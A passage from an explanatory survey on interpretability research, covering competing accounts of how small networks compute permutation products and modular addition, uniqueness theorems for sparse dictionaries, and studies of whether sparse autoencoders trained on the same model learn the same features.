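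### How networks combine permutations

Researchers have also published competing accounts of the same kind of network. One dispute concerns a network that takes two rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements, combined in this way, form what mathematicians call a group.

According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the rearrangement that matches the product. Mathematicians call such a translation into matrices a representation.

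Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) described different steps in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. On their account, a neuron typically becomes active when the combined rearrangement doesn't make a particular move, such as object 2 to position 4. It then raises the scores of all the rearrangements that don't make that move. Together, many such neurons give the right answer the highest score. The rearrangements that do make the move form a set called a coset.

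Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined. Each neuron's weights come from the entries of one representation's matrices and are also nearly constant on cosets. The two accounts are therefore compatible as descriptions of neurons, but they compete as accounts of the algorithm, and Wu and colleagues consider both incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' account leaves many of the weights unspecified, and some choices of those weights would make the network perform badly.

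Wu and colleagues fill in the missing steps with geometry. They use five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, one for each object. Rearranging the objects moves the points among themselves, and the matrices describe these moves. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, so at least 25. They prove that a set of input weights with both of the earlier patterns must have this form. Their account also explains why networks in the 2023 work learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The rarer one needs ten points, and therefore 100 neurons.

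Causal interventions had not settled the dispute. Stander and colleagues had used them to support the coset account, but when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not work as that account describes, the results still favored the coset account.

Compact proofs offer another way to test an explanation. The explanation is used to build an idealised network, and a program then calculates how far the real network could differ from it. If the difference is too small to change the answer, the real network must be right on that input. A good explanation should guarantee high accuracy with less computation than running every input. Across 100 networks, the coset account guaranteed no accuracy above 0%. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input.

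The zeros are weak evidence against the coset account, because an informal explanation can be turned into a proof in many ways, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the way they chose may have been too pessimistic. The successes are much stronger evidence, because a false account would be unlikely to yield a tight guarantee. Even so, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of how training leads individual neurons to specialise in particular representations.

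### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers train networks to do it with, for example, 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks tend to place the numbers around a circle, and Neel Nanda and others concluded that the networks then add the angles of the two input numbers, as we do when we move the hand of a clock.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described another method, in which the network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line, much like identifying a slice of pizza. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the two methods give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

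$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Here $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and doesn't identify their sum. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

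Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant. Attention sets how strongly each input position influences another, and ordinary attention lets a network multiply quantities, as the clock method requires. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. That network's score for the right answer also depended heavily on $a-b$, but the ordinary network's did not.

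*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and pizza methods are versions of one algorithm. The algorithm resembles using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a range of neighbouring answers on one circle, and combining several circles singles out the right answer. This unifies the two accounts at a coarser level of detail, as "sorting" covers sorting upwards and downwards, but they could still be rivals at the finer level.

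Several of the same researchers then challenged the finer distinction. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, studying all the neurons that use the same circle as one group. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons filled a disc, as the pizza method predicts, rather than tracing out the circle expected if the ordinary network added angles. The two kinds of attention also gave very similar results across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

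The new evidence undercuts the claim that the ordinary network adds angles before its neurons act. But the two networks still differ sharply on the original measurements, and similar activations in one layer don't guarantee that the later steps are the same.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent only if they share all their implementations. They turn this definition into a way to compare two networks without first working out what either one does.

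Congruity is a score for whether two networks share an interpretation. To compute it, researchers make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then measure how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an interpretation, each should resemble its own variants about as closely as it resembles the other network. Congruity is 1 when these comparisons come out even and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variants.

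For their list-checking task, Sun and Toneva built 100 networks for each of the six procedures. Networks that sort had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with networks that count. On the name task, average congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

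The test requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so uncertainty about a language model's circuits makes the test's results uncertain too. It also compares activations only through linear functions, so it may miss nonlinear similarities. And it can't be used to decide between rival accounts of a single network, since comparing the XOR network with itself would give a high score whichever account was right. Sun and Toneva's definition allows one network to implement two interpretations that are not equivalent, which is how they understand the results of Méloux and colleagues.

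## When a sparse dictionary is unique

Several circuits or algorithms can fit one small network, but the choice of dictionary might be less ambiguous. Training pushes an SAE to reconstruct activations from only a few atoms. If only one dictionary can do that, every successful training run will find it, and researchers won't have to choose among several.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two questions. The first is whether each activation has only one sparse code, given the dictionary. The second is whether only one dictionary could have produced the activations, given only the activations. Mathematicians call a code or a dictionary identifiable when it is unique in this sense. A dictionary can be identifiable even when some of its codes are not.

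### Two codes from one dictionary

Take three atoms of length 1 in a plane, at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The middle atom is the sum of the other two, so

$$d_1 + 2d_2 = 3d_1 + 2d_3 = (2, \sqrt3).$$

Both codes are exact, and each has two active atoms. An SAE objective that only limits the number of active atoms therefore doesn't distinguish between them. An objective that penalises the sum of the strengths gives the first code a lower penalty, because its strengths sum to 3 instead of 5, but the activation might still have come from the second.

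The dictionary of "blue" (1,0), "square" (0,1) and "blue square" (1,1)/√2 has the same problem. The activation (2,1) is "blue" at strength 2 plus "square" at strength 1, but it is also "blue" at strength 1 plus "blue square" at strength √2. Any dictionary that contains two properties and their sum will have ties like this once two atoms can be active together.

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, describe the general case. If a few atoms cancel out when we add them with suitable strengths, we can move some of them to the other side of the equation and get two sparse codes for one vector. The restricted isometry property rules this out. A dictionary $D$ has the property at order $s$ if some $\delta$ below 1 satisfies

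$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every code $z$ with at most $s$ active atoms. Here $\|z\|^2$ is the sum of the squared strengths and $\|Dz\|^2$ is the squared length of the vector they produce. In words, any $s$ atoms behave roughly as if they were perpendicular, so they can't cancel out.

If two codes each have at most $k$ active atoms, they differ in at most $2k$ places, so we need the property at order $2k$. In the example, the codes (1,2,0) and (3,0,2) differ by (−2,2,−2). The squares of these entries add up to 12, but the atoms weighted by them add up to the zero vector. The property would require 0 to be at least $12(1-\delta)$, which is impossible when $\delta$ is below 1.

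A simpler test uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its atoms that can cancel out. According to a theorem in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a code is the unique sparsest one if its number of active atoms is less than half the spark. The three atoms in the plane have a spark of three, so the theorem covers only codes with a single active atom. The test also ignores near-cancellations, so it is less informative about noisy data.

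A dictionary can have the restricted isometry property even if it has far more atoms than dimensions. Random directions almost always have it when the number of dimensions is at least a constant times $k\log(m/k)$, where $m$ is the number of atoms and $k$ is the number active at once. For a million atoms with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that this is about 920 dimensions, leaving out the constant. Many language models have several thousand. Checking whether a particular dictionary has the property is much harder. With 4,096 atoms, of which 40 are active at a time, there are more than $10^{169}$ sets of 80 atoms to examine.

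Even when the sparse code is unique, an SAE might not recover it. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step, like an ordinary SAE's, cannot recover every sparse code when there are more atoms than dimensions. Two SAEs could therefore have the same good dictionary but activate different atoms for the same input.

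### One dictionary for the data

If each activation is a multiple of a single atom, the activations lie along lines, one for each atom, and we can read the dictionary off those lines. If each activation combines two atoms, the activations fill planes instead, and each atom lies along the line where its planes cross. Any other dictionary that rebuilds the data from two atoms at a time has to cover the same planes, so its atoms lie along the same lines.

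Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general uniqueness theorem. They assume that each activation is a weighted combination of at most $k$ atoms from a dictionary of $m$ atoms, and that no two different combinations of this kind produce the same activation. Given enough varied samples, any dictionary of $m$ atoms that reconstructs every sample from at most $k$ atoms has the same atoms as the original, apart from their order and scale.

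One version of the uniqueness theorem requires $k+1$ random samples for every possible set of $k$ atoms, which comes to about $10^{98}$ samples for 4,096 atoms with 40 active. The result in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) requires only on the order of $n \log n$ samples in $n$ dimensions, but it applies to dictionaries with exactly as many atoms as dimensions, and SAEs usually have many more atoms than that.

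These theorems also assume exactly sparse data, which *Dictionary Identification* (2009) calls unrealistic. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) allows for noise and doesn't require every combination of atoms to occur. It does require that, for each atom, the sets of active atoms containing it have no other atom in common. The coloured shapes meet this condition, since "blue" occurs with squares, circles and triangles. If every blue object were square, nobody could tell "blue" and "square" apart using the activations.

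The strengths have to vary too. If every colour and shape always has strength 1, there are only nine different activations, and the dictionary of nine combinations rebuilds each of them with one atom. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, a single "blue square" atom can't rebuild all the blue squares, because its direction is fixed.

Extra atoms quickly weaken the guarantee. The true dictionary for the shapes has six atoms, and each colour or shape occurs in three of the nine combinations. Garfinkle and Hillar's formula guarantees that a seven-atom dictionary that fits the data contains close copies of at least four of the six true atoms. The guarantee drops to two with eight atoms and to none with nine. Researchers choose the size of an SAE without knowing how many features there are.

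An SAE trained only to minimize reconstruction error can reach almost zero error even though its atoms match none of the true features. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) found such SAEs using synthetic data with known features, in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Low error is therefore evidence for a dictionary only if the conditions that make it unique also hold.

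### A condition that researchers can measure

Nelson and colleagues try to connect these theorems to SAEs. They first prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. Their example includes two perpendicular atoms, (1,0) and (0,1), and two tilted atoms in the same plane, such as (2,1)/√5 and (1,2)/√5. Either pair can rebuild any point in the plane. For instance, (1,1) is the sum of the perpendicular atoms, each at strength 1, or of the tilted atoms, each at about 0.75. For any encoder that uses this plane, another encoder has the same reconstruction error but activates different atoms on some inputs.

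This impossibility theorem shows that a bad dictionary exists, but not that training finds one. Nelson and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the result when they say it shows that SAEs are highly unstable. All the atoms in the dictionary they construct lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions, so it would be a very poor dictionary for a language model. Still, the theorem is a reason to compare codes as well as dictionaries.

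Their positive result uses a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, which requires the inequality to hold only for the combined set of atoms active on either of two inputs in the data. Garfinkle and Hillar had already shown that this can be enough to recover a dictionary. In one of their examples, two pairs of atoms can produce the same vector, but the dictionary is still unique because one pair never occurs.

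Nelson and colleagues then prove that two SAEs trained on the same data have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if the following conditions hold:

- Both dictionaries satisfy the approximate restricted isometry property, with $\delta$ below 1.
- For every atom, there are two inputs whose active atoms have only that atom in common.
- Whenever a set of $k$ atoms is active, their strengths vary enough to fill some region of $k$-dimensional space.
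- The activations have a maximum size.
- Both SAEs reconstruct every activation with an error below a certain threshold.

The proof uses the same geometry as before. Each set of active atoms spans a flat patch, and the atoms lie where patches cross. If both SAEs have low reconstruction error, their patches must line up, so their atoms must too. The differences between the two SAEs' atoms and between their codes shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

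The published proof had a gap, which the researchers found when they wrote it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They had assumed that each set of active atoms comes with one varied batch of codes. The proof also requires the inputs in that batch to share a set of active atoms in the second SAE, so they made the condition on strengths stricter. They also found that they could drop the assumptions that any two atoms sometimes occur on separate inputs and that the strengths are the best possible for the chosen atoms.

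The error threshold is very strict. Even with perpendicular atoms, the error can be at most $\zeta/(24\sqrt{k})$, where $\zeta$ measures how varied the strengths are. With $k=40$ and activations of length 1, this is less than 0.7% of an activation's length. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had average squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18, or errors of about 40% of the length. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that those SAEs learned the same dictionary, though they may have.

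It is also unclear whether their dictionaries satisfy the first condition. Nelson and colleagues measure this with a score that adds up the squared cosines between each atom and the others in a set, then averages over the atoms. Perpendicular atoms score 0, and the three atoms at 60° intervals score 0.5. The dictionaries for the language model scored between 0.11 and 0.18 on sets of 80 atoms, close to the score of about 0.10 for random directions. But a single exact cancellation among 80 atoms would break the condition and might add only about 0.013 to the score, so a low average doesn't rule one out.

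### Lower error, less agreement

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a standard SAE that keeps the 40 largest strengths. The first allows negative strengths, so the dictionary doesn't need separate atoms for opposite directions. The second adds the score above to the training loss as a penalty. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times, taking into account which atoms are already active.

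They trained several copies of each version from different random starting points and matched the atoms across copies. Atom similarity is the average cosine between matched atoms. Overlap is the number of atoms active in both copies divided by the number active in either. Code difference also compares how strongly the atoms are active, and is 0 for identical codes. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The real activations came from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image network.

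| Data | SAE | Squared error | Atom similarity | Overlap | Code difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Standard | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.882 |
| | Negative strengths | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.557 |
| | With penalty too | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.558 |
| | With multistep encoder too | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| | Negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
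| | With penalty too | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| | With multistep encoder too | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2 | Standard | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| | Negative strengths | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| | With penalty too | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
| | With multistep encoder too | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

On the synthetic data, the full version agrees almost perfectly from run to run. Part of the improvement arises because the true strengths in this data can be positive or negative, while the standard SAE allows only positive ones. The penalty made no difference, presumably because random directions are already close to perpendicular.

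The multistep encoder made the difference. Before adding it, Nelson and colleagues gave the learned dictionaries to a separate algorithm that picks atoms one at a time. The overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were good and the SAEs' own encoders were the problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the opposite in their synthetic tests. A better algorithm didn't help with the dictionaries their SAEs had learned, because the atoms pointed in the wrong directions, but it recovered the codes almost perfectly when given the true dictionary.

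With real activations, the multistep encoder had the lowest error and the lowest overlap between copies. On Pythia, its overlap of 0.375 means that two copies share roughly 22 of their 40 active atoms on a typical input. The atoms' strengths still differed less between copies than in the standard SAE, so many of the disagreements may involve weakly active atoms. On DINOv2, the strengths differed slightly more than in the standard SAE.

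Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck before it reaches the best solution. Alternatively, real activations may have many 40-atom codes that are almost equally good, and a more flexible encoder may be able to reach more of them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Greater agreement didn't make the SAEs noticeably more useful either. On a test of how well the Pythia SAEs pick out known concepts, all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

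### Agreeing on the wrong atoms

If a training method reliably finds the network's own parts, different runs must find the same parts. Nelson and colleagues call this a "bare minimum" requirement. If the runs disagree, one could still be right, but we couldn't tell which by comparing them.

Consistent runs don't show that a method has found the true features, because runs can agree on the wrong answer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name the two properties separately in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. A method has statistical identifiability if its runs are consistent, and structural identifiability if they consistently recover the hidden factors that produced the data. Proving structural identifiability takes extra assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers can test statistical identifiability on any network by training twice, but they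 have no list of a language model's true features to test structural identifiability against.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives a simple case of consistent error. The first of two perpendicular features occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur together on 10%, and the second never occurs alone. An SAE with room for one atom should learn the first feature, which would leave an average squared error of 0.10, but tilting the atom about 17° towards the second feature reduces the error to 0.07. The loss has only one minimum, so every run that reaches it will learn the same mixture.

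A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used synthetic data with 50 features, about 11 of them present at a time, and trained an SAE with 50 atoms but a limit of five active on average. The trained SAE had a lower squared error (2.73) than one built from the true features (4.88). In a smaller test, they started an SAE at the true features with the limit slightly too low, and training moved the SAE away from those features. They prove that this will happen whenever the limit is too low, and they think most SAEs in use have this fault.

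Sparse dictionary learning might recover the hidden factors in the data without revealing the parts the network uses. If colours and shapes vary independently in both presence and strength, every run might find separate "blue" and "square" atoms, even if the later layers respond only to blue squares.

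## Whether trained dictionaries agree

The uniqueness theorems depend on conditions that are hard to check in a language model. Researchers can instead train several SAEs and compare their dictionaries. The share of atoms in common ranges from under 2% to more than 70% in published results, partly because training methods and the rules for counting two atoms as the same differ between studies.

### Different starting weights

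Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights.

Each atom has a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction, and an encoder direction, which determines the activations it responds to. An algorithm paired the atoms one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners, once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions. Paulo and Belrose counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46° or less). Two unrelated directions are unlikely to be this close, because in hundreds of dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular.

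By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their atoms. On the larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 atoms shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched atoms had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to a few letters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

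Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that SAEs can agree much more if researchers choose their type and settings well. They also paired atoms one to one, but they used only the decoder directions and reported an average:

$$\text{agreement}(A, A') = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos\big(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|.$$

Here $a_i$ is one of the $m$ atoms in dictionary $A$, and $\pi$ pairs it with an atom in dictionary $A'$. On Pythia-160M, SAEs that have 16,384 atoms and keep only the $k$ largest strengths scored 0.80.

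The 80% comes from adding up the cosines of the pairs, not from counting shared atoms, so a pair with a cosine of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the sum, although Paulo and Belrose would have rejected it. Song and colleagues also selected the settings with the highest agreement. Still, 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Their dictionaries were half the size and came from a different part of the model, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

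The two groups disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues got the highest scores from SAEs with a fixed limit on active atoms, whereas Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got the same ranking as Paulo and Belrose in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which used GPT-2. They called an atom stable if at least 95% of the other runs had an atom with a decoder cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. With about the same number of active atoms, 81% of the atoms were stable under the penalty and 52% under the fixed limit. But the penalised SAEs accounted for only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the SAEs with a fixed limit. Song and colleagues may have got the opposite ranking because their penalised SAEs had many rarely active atoms, which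 match poorly and lower an average taken over the whole dictionary.

Agreement also falls when the limit on active atoms rises. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three limits. With 64 active atoms, 64% of the atoms in one dictionary had a close match in both of the others. This share fell to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. At the highest limit most atoms were hardly ever active, but only about 16% of the rest recurred. At the two lower limits, the strengths of matched atoms on the same text had a median correlation of 0.90.

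Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, got a very different result from Lim and colleagues on the same layer of the same model. Three SAEs shared under 2% of their atoms by the strict rule that uses both encoder and decoder. Fewer than 10% matched even when only the decoder counted, so the matching rule can't explain the gap. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as large, and the amount of training may have differed too.

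Adding a penalty on large weights raised the strict figure to about 35% of the surviving atoms. However, with a limit of 40 active atoms, only 1,699 of 16,384 atoms survived, so roughly 600 were shared, compared with fewer than 330 before. Much of the improvement in the percentage therefore came from removing atoms that didn't match.

### What the unmatched atoms have in common

Rare atoms tend to match worst. Song and colleagues found that the average cosine between partners in their SAEs was 0.51 for the rarest group of atoms and 0.96 for the most common. They suggest that an SAE has too few atoms to cover all the rare features in text, so different runs cover different ones.

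Dictionaries can also disagree because they have too many atoms. In a synthetic test with 80 true features, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms. The learned atoms scored 0.95 against the true features, but different SAEs scored only 0.77 against each other, because each used its spare atoms differently. Runs can therefore score low against each other even when every run has found the true features.

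Gerasimov and colleagues studied the atoms that almost never reappear in other runs, which made up about 10% of the dictionary in their main experiment with 96 SAEs. Deleting a set of these atoms damaged the reconstruction less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable atoms lay in roughly the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed.

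Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example of how trained dictionaries can disagree, with 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs reliably found the 80, but an atom for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many pairs of atoms can rebuild the same plane, like the perpendicular and tilted pairs in Nelson and colleagues' proof, so two researchers with different SAEs could agree on the plane but name different parts within it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable atom in a language model arises this way.

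### More training data

More training reduces the disagreement between dictionaries but doesn't remove it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of atoms that almost never reappear fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, even after training on 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the amount of data separately. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, these are the shares of atoms that matched the 500-million version:

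| Activations used | SAE with a penalty on strengths | SAE with a limit on the average number of active atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction improved much sooner. SAEs trained on 5 million activations preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million. For the SAE with only 2.2% of its atoms in common, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder still gave the same partner for 67% of the atoms. Most atoms therefore had a recognisable counterpart that pointed in a rather different direction.

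These figures compare dictionaries trained on different amounts of data, not with different seeds. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched atom has the same position in both dictionaries. That is very unlikely among thousands of atoms unless the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds might agree even less. The experiment also doesn't show how well two 500-million versions would match each other.

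### Larger dictionaries

Atoms can also change as a dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues cite an atom for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, that atom split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. This kind of feature splitting can be harmless.

Absorption is more misleading. Suppose one atom stands for "starts with L" and another for "lion". An SAE can make its code sparser by adding the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" atom, so that the "starts with L" atom stays inactive on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one feature always implies another, such a change can keep the reconstruction perfect while lowering the sparsity penalty. The "starts with L" atom remains in the dictionary, but it now has exceptions that are missing from its label.

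Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out whether larger dictionaries add only detail. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms. For each atom in a larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. If the cosine was below 0.7, they called the atom novel. (For Gemma 2 they set the threshold at 0.4, so the boundary is partly a matter of judgement.)

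Adding a novel atom to the smaller SAE usually reduced its error. Adding one of the other atoms usually increased the error because the SAE then represented the same information twice, so Leask and colleagues replaced the smaller SAE's counterparts with these atoms. Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest atoms in the smallest SAE had cosine similarities with it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary was incomplete because it had missed some information altogether.

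Some atoms that weren't novel resembled several atoms in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" atom resembles both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues then trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained to rebuild each of another SAE's atoms from a few simpler directions. Theirs rebuilt 49,152 atoms from a dictionary of 2,304 directions, using about four for each atom. An atom for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

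The parts seem to carry meaning. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the atoms. Many people are famous, German and scientific, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from them may be in the other 45%.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of SAE gives a list of units that is unique, complete and atomic, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They don't rule out that such units exist and that another method could find them.

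### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a single correct dictionary could produce most of these results. They start from a postulate about a model's representation $f(x)$ of an input $x$:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x).$$

The $M$ columns of the matrix $A$ are the true atoms. The code $z(x)$ gives their strengths, which are nonnegative, with at most $K$ nonzero. $A$ must also satisfy a version of the restricted isometry property, so that different sparse codes produce different vectors.

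Their first theorem compares $A$ with any other dictionary that satisfies the same kind of condition and reproduces $f(x)$ exactly. If the codes are rich enough, every such dictionary needs at least $K$ active atoms. One with fewer than $M$ atoms needs at least $2K$ active atoms on some inputs. A dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ must be $A$ with its atoms reordered. This result is stronger than earlier uniqueness theorems, which mostly compared dictionaries of one size.

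Richness is a strong condition. For every set of $K$ atoms, some inputs must use only those atoms, with strengths too varied to fit in finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. If the atoms are colours and shapes and $K$ is 2, some objects would have to be both red and blue. No finite set of inputs can meet the condition when $K$ is at least 2, because its codes lie on finitely many lines. Real text can therefore only approximate the case the theorem describes.

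Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word each time. But to describe a tree alone, this person would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". Similarly, a "blue square" atom is economical until blue circles and red squares appear.

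### Which atoms come first

An SAE usually has fewer atoms than the number of features it would need. The recovery principle, Peng and colleagues' second theorem, covers this case. Number the true atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active. An SAE with $m$ atoms recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the size of either dictionary. The sum measures how often all the atoms beyond the first $m$ occur. As the SAE grows, this sum shrinks and rarer atoms meet the condition.

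The theorem assumes that the SAE has the right limit $K$ and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that strengths vary and that no atom always accompanies another. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee is weak. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, an SAE with 10,000 atoms is guaranteed to recover only about 100 of them, up to a constant factor. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations.

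A third theorem covers features that imply others, as "lion" implies "starts with L". It guarantees that a large enough SAE has separate atoms that respond to the broad feature and to each narrow one. This is compatible with the proof about absorption because the two results rest on different assumptions. Peng and colleagues allow "lion" to be stronger than "starts with L". An atom that combined both features would then sometimes add too much of the "starts with L" direction, and the broad atom couldn't cancel the excess because strengths can't be negative.

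The theory gives three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 atoms. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. To compare dictionaries, they paired atoms one to one and required a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

If larger SAEs keep the common atoms, many atoms in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. In SAEs of size 4,096, 73% of atoms had such matches for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69% for Nvidia's Nemotron. When a match instead required a correlation of 0.7 between the atoms' strengths, the figures were 60% and 66%.

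SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Across pairs of five datasets, they shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. Some of the datasets overlapped, which probably raised these percentages. But principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, found at most 15% of the same directions between the same datasets, and usually about 1%.

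The theory also predicts that a broad atom lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough to hold it alongside the narrow ones. On average, SAEs recovered known categories of prefixes, places and species best at the two largest sizes. In the Gemini SAEs, an atom for inputs starting with "a" disappeared and came back. The table gives the share of inputs with each prefix on which the broadest "a" atom was active:

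| Atoms in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

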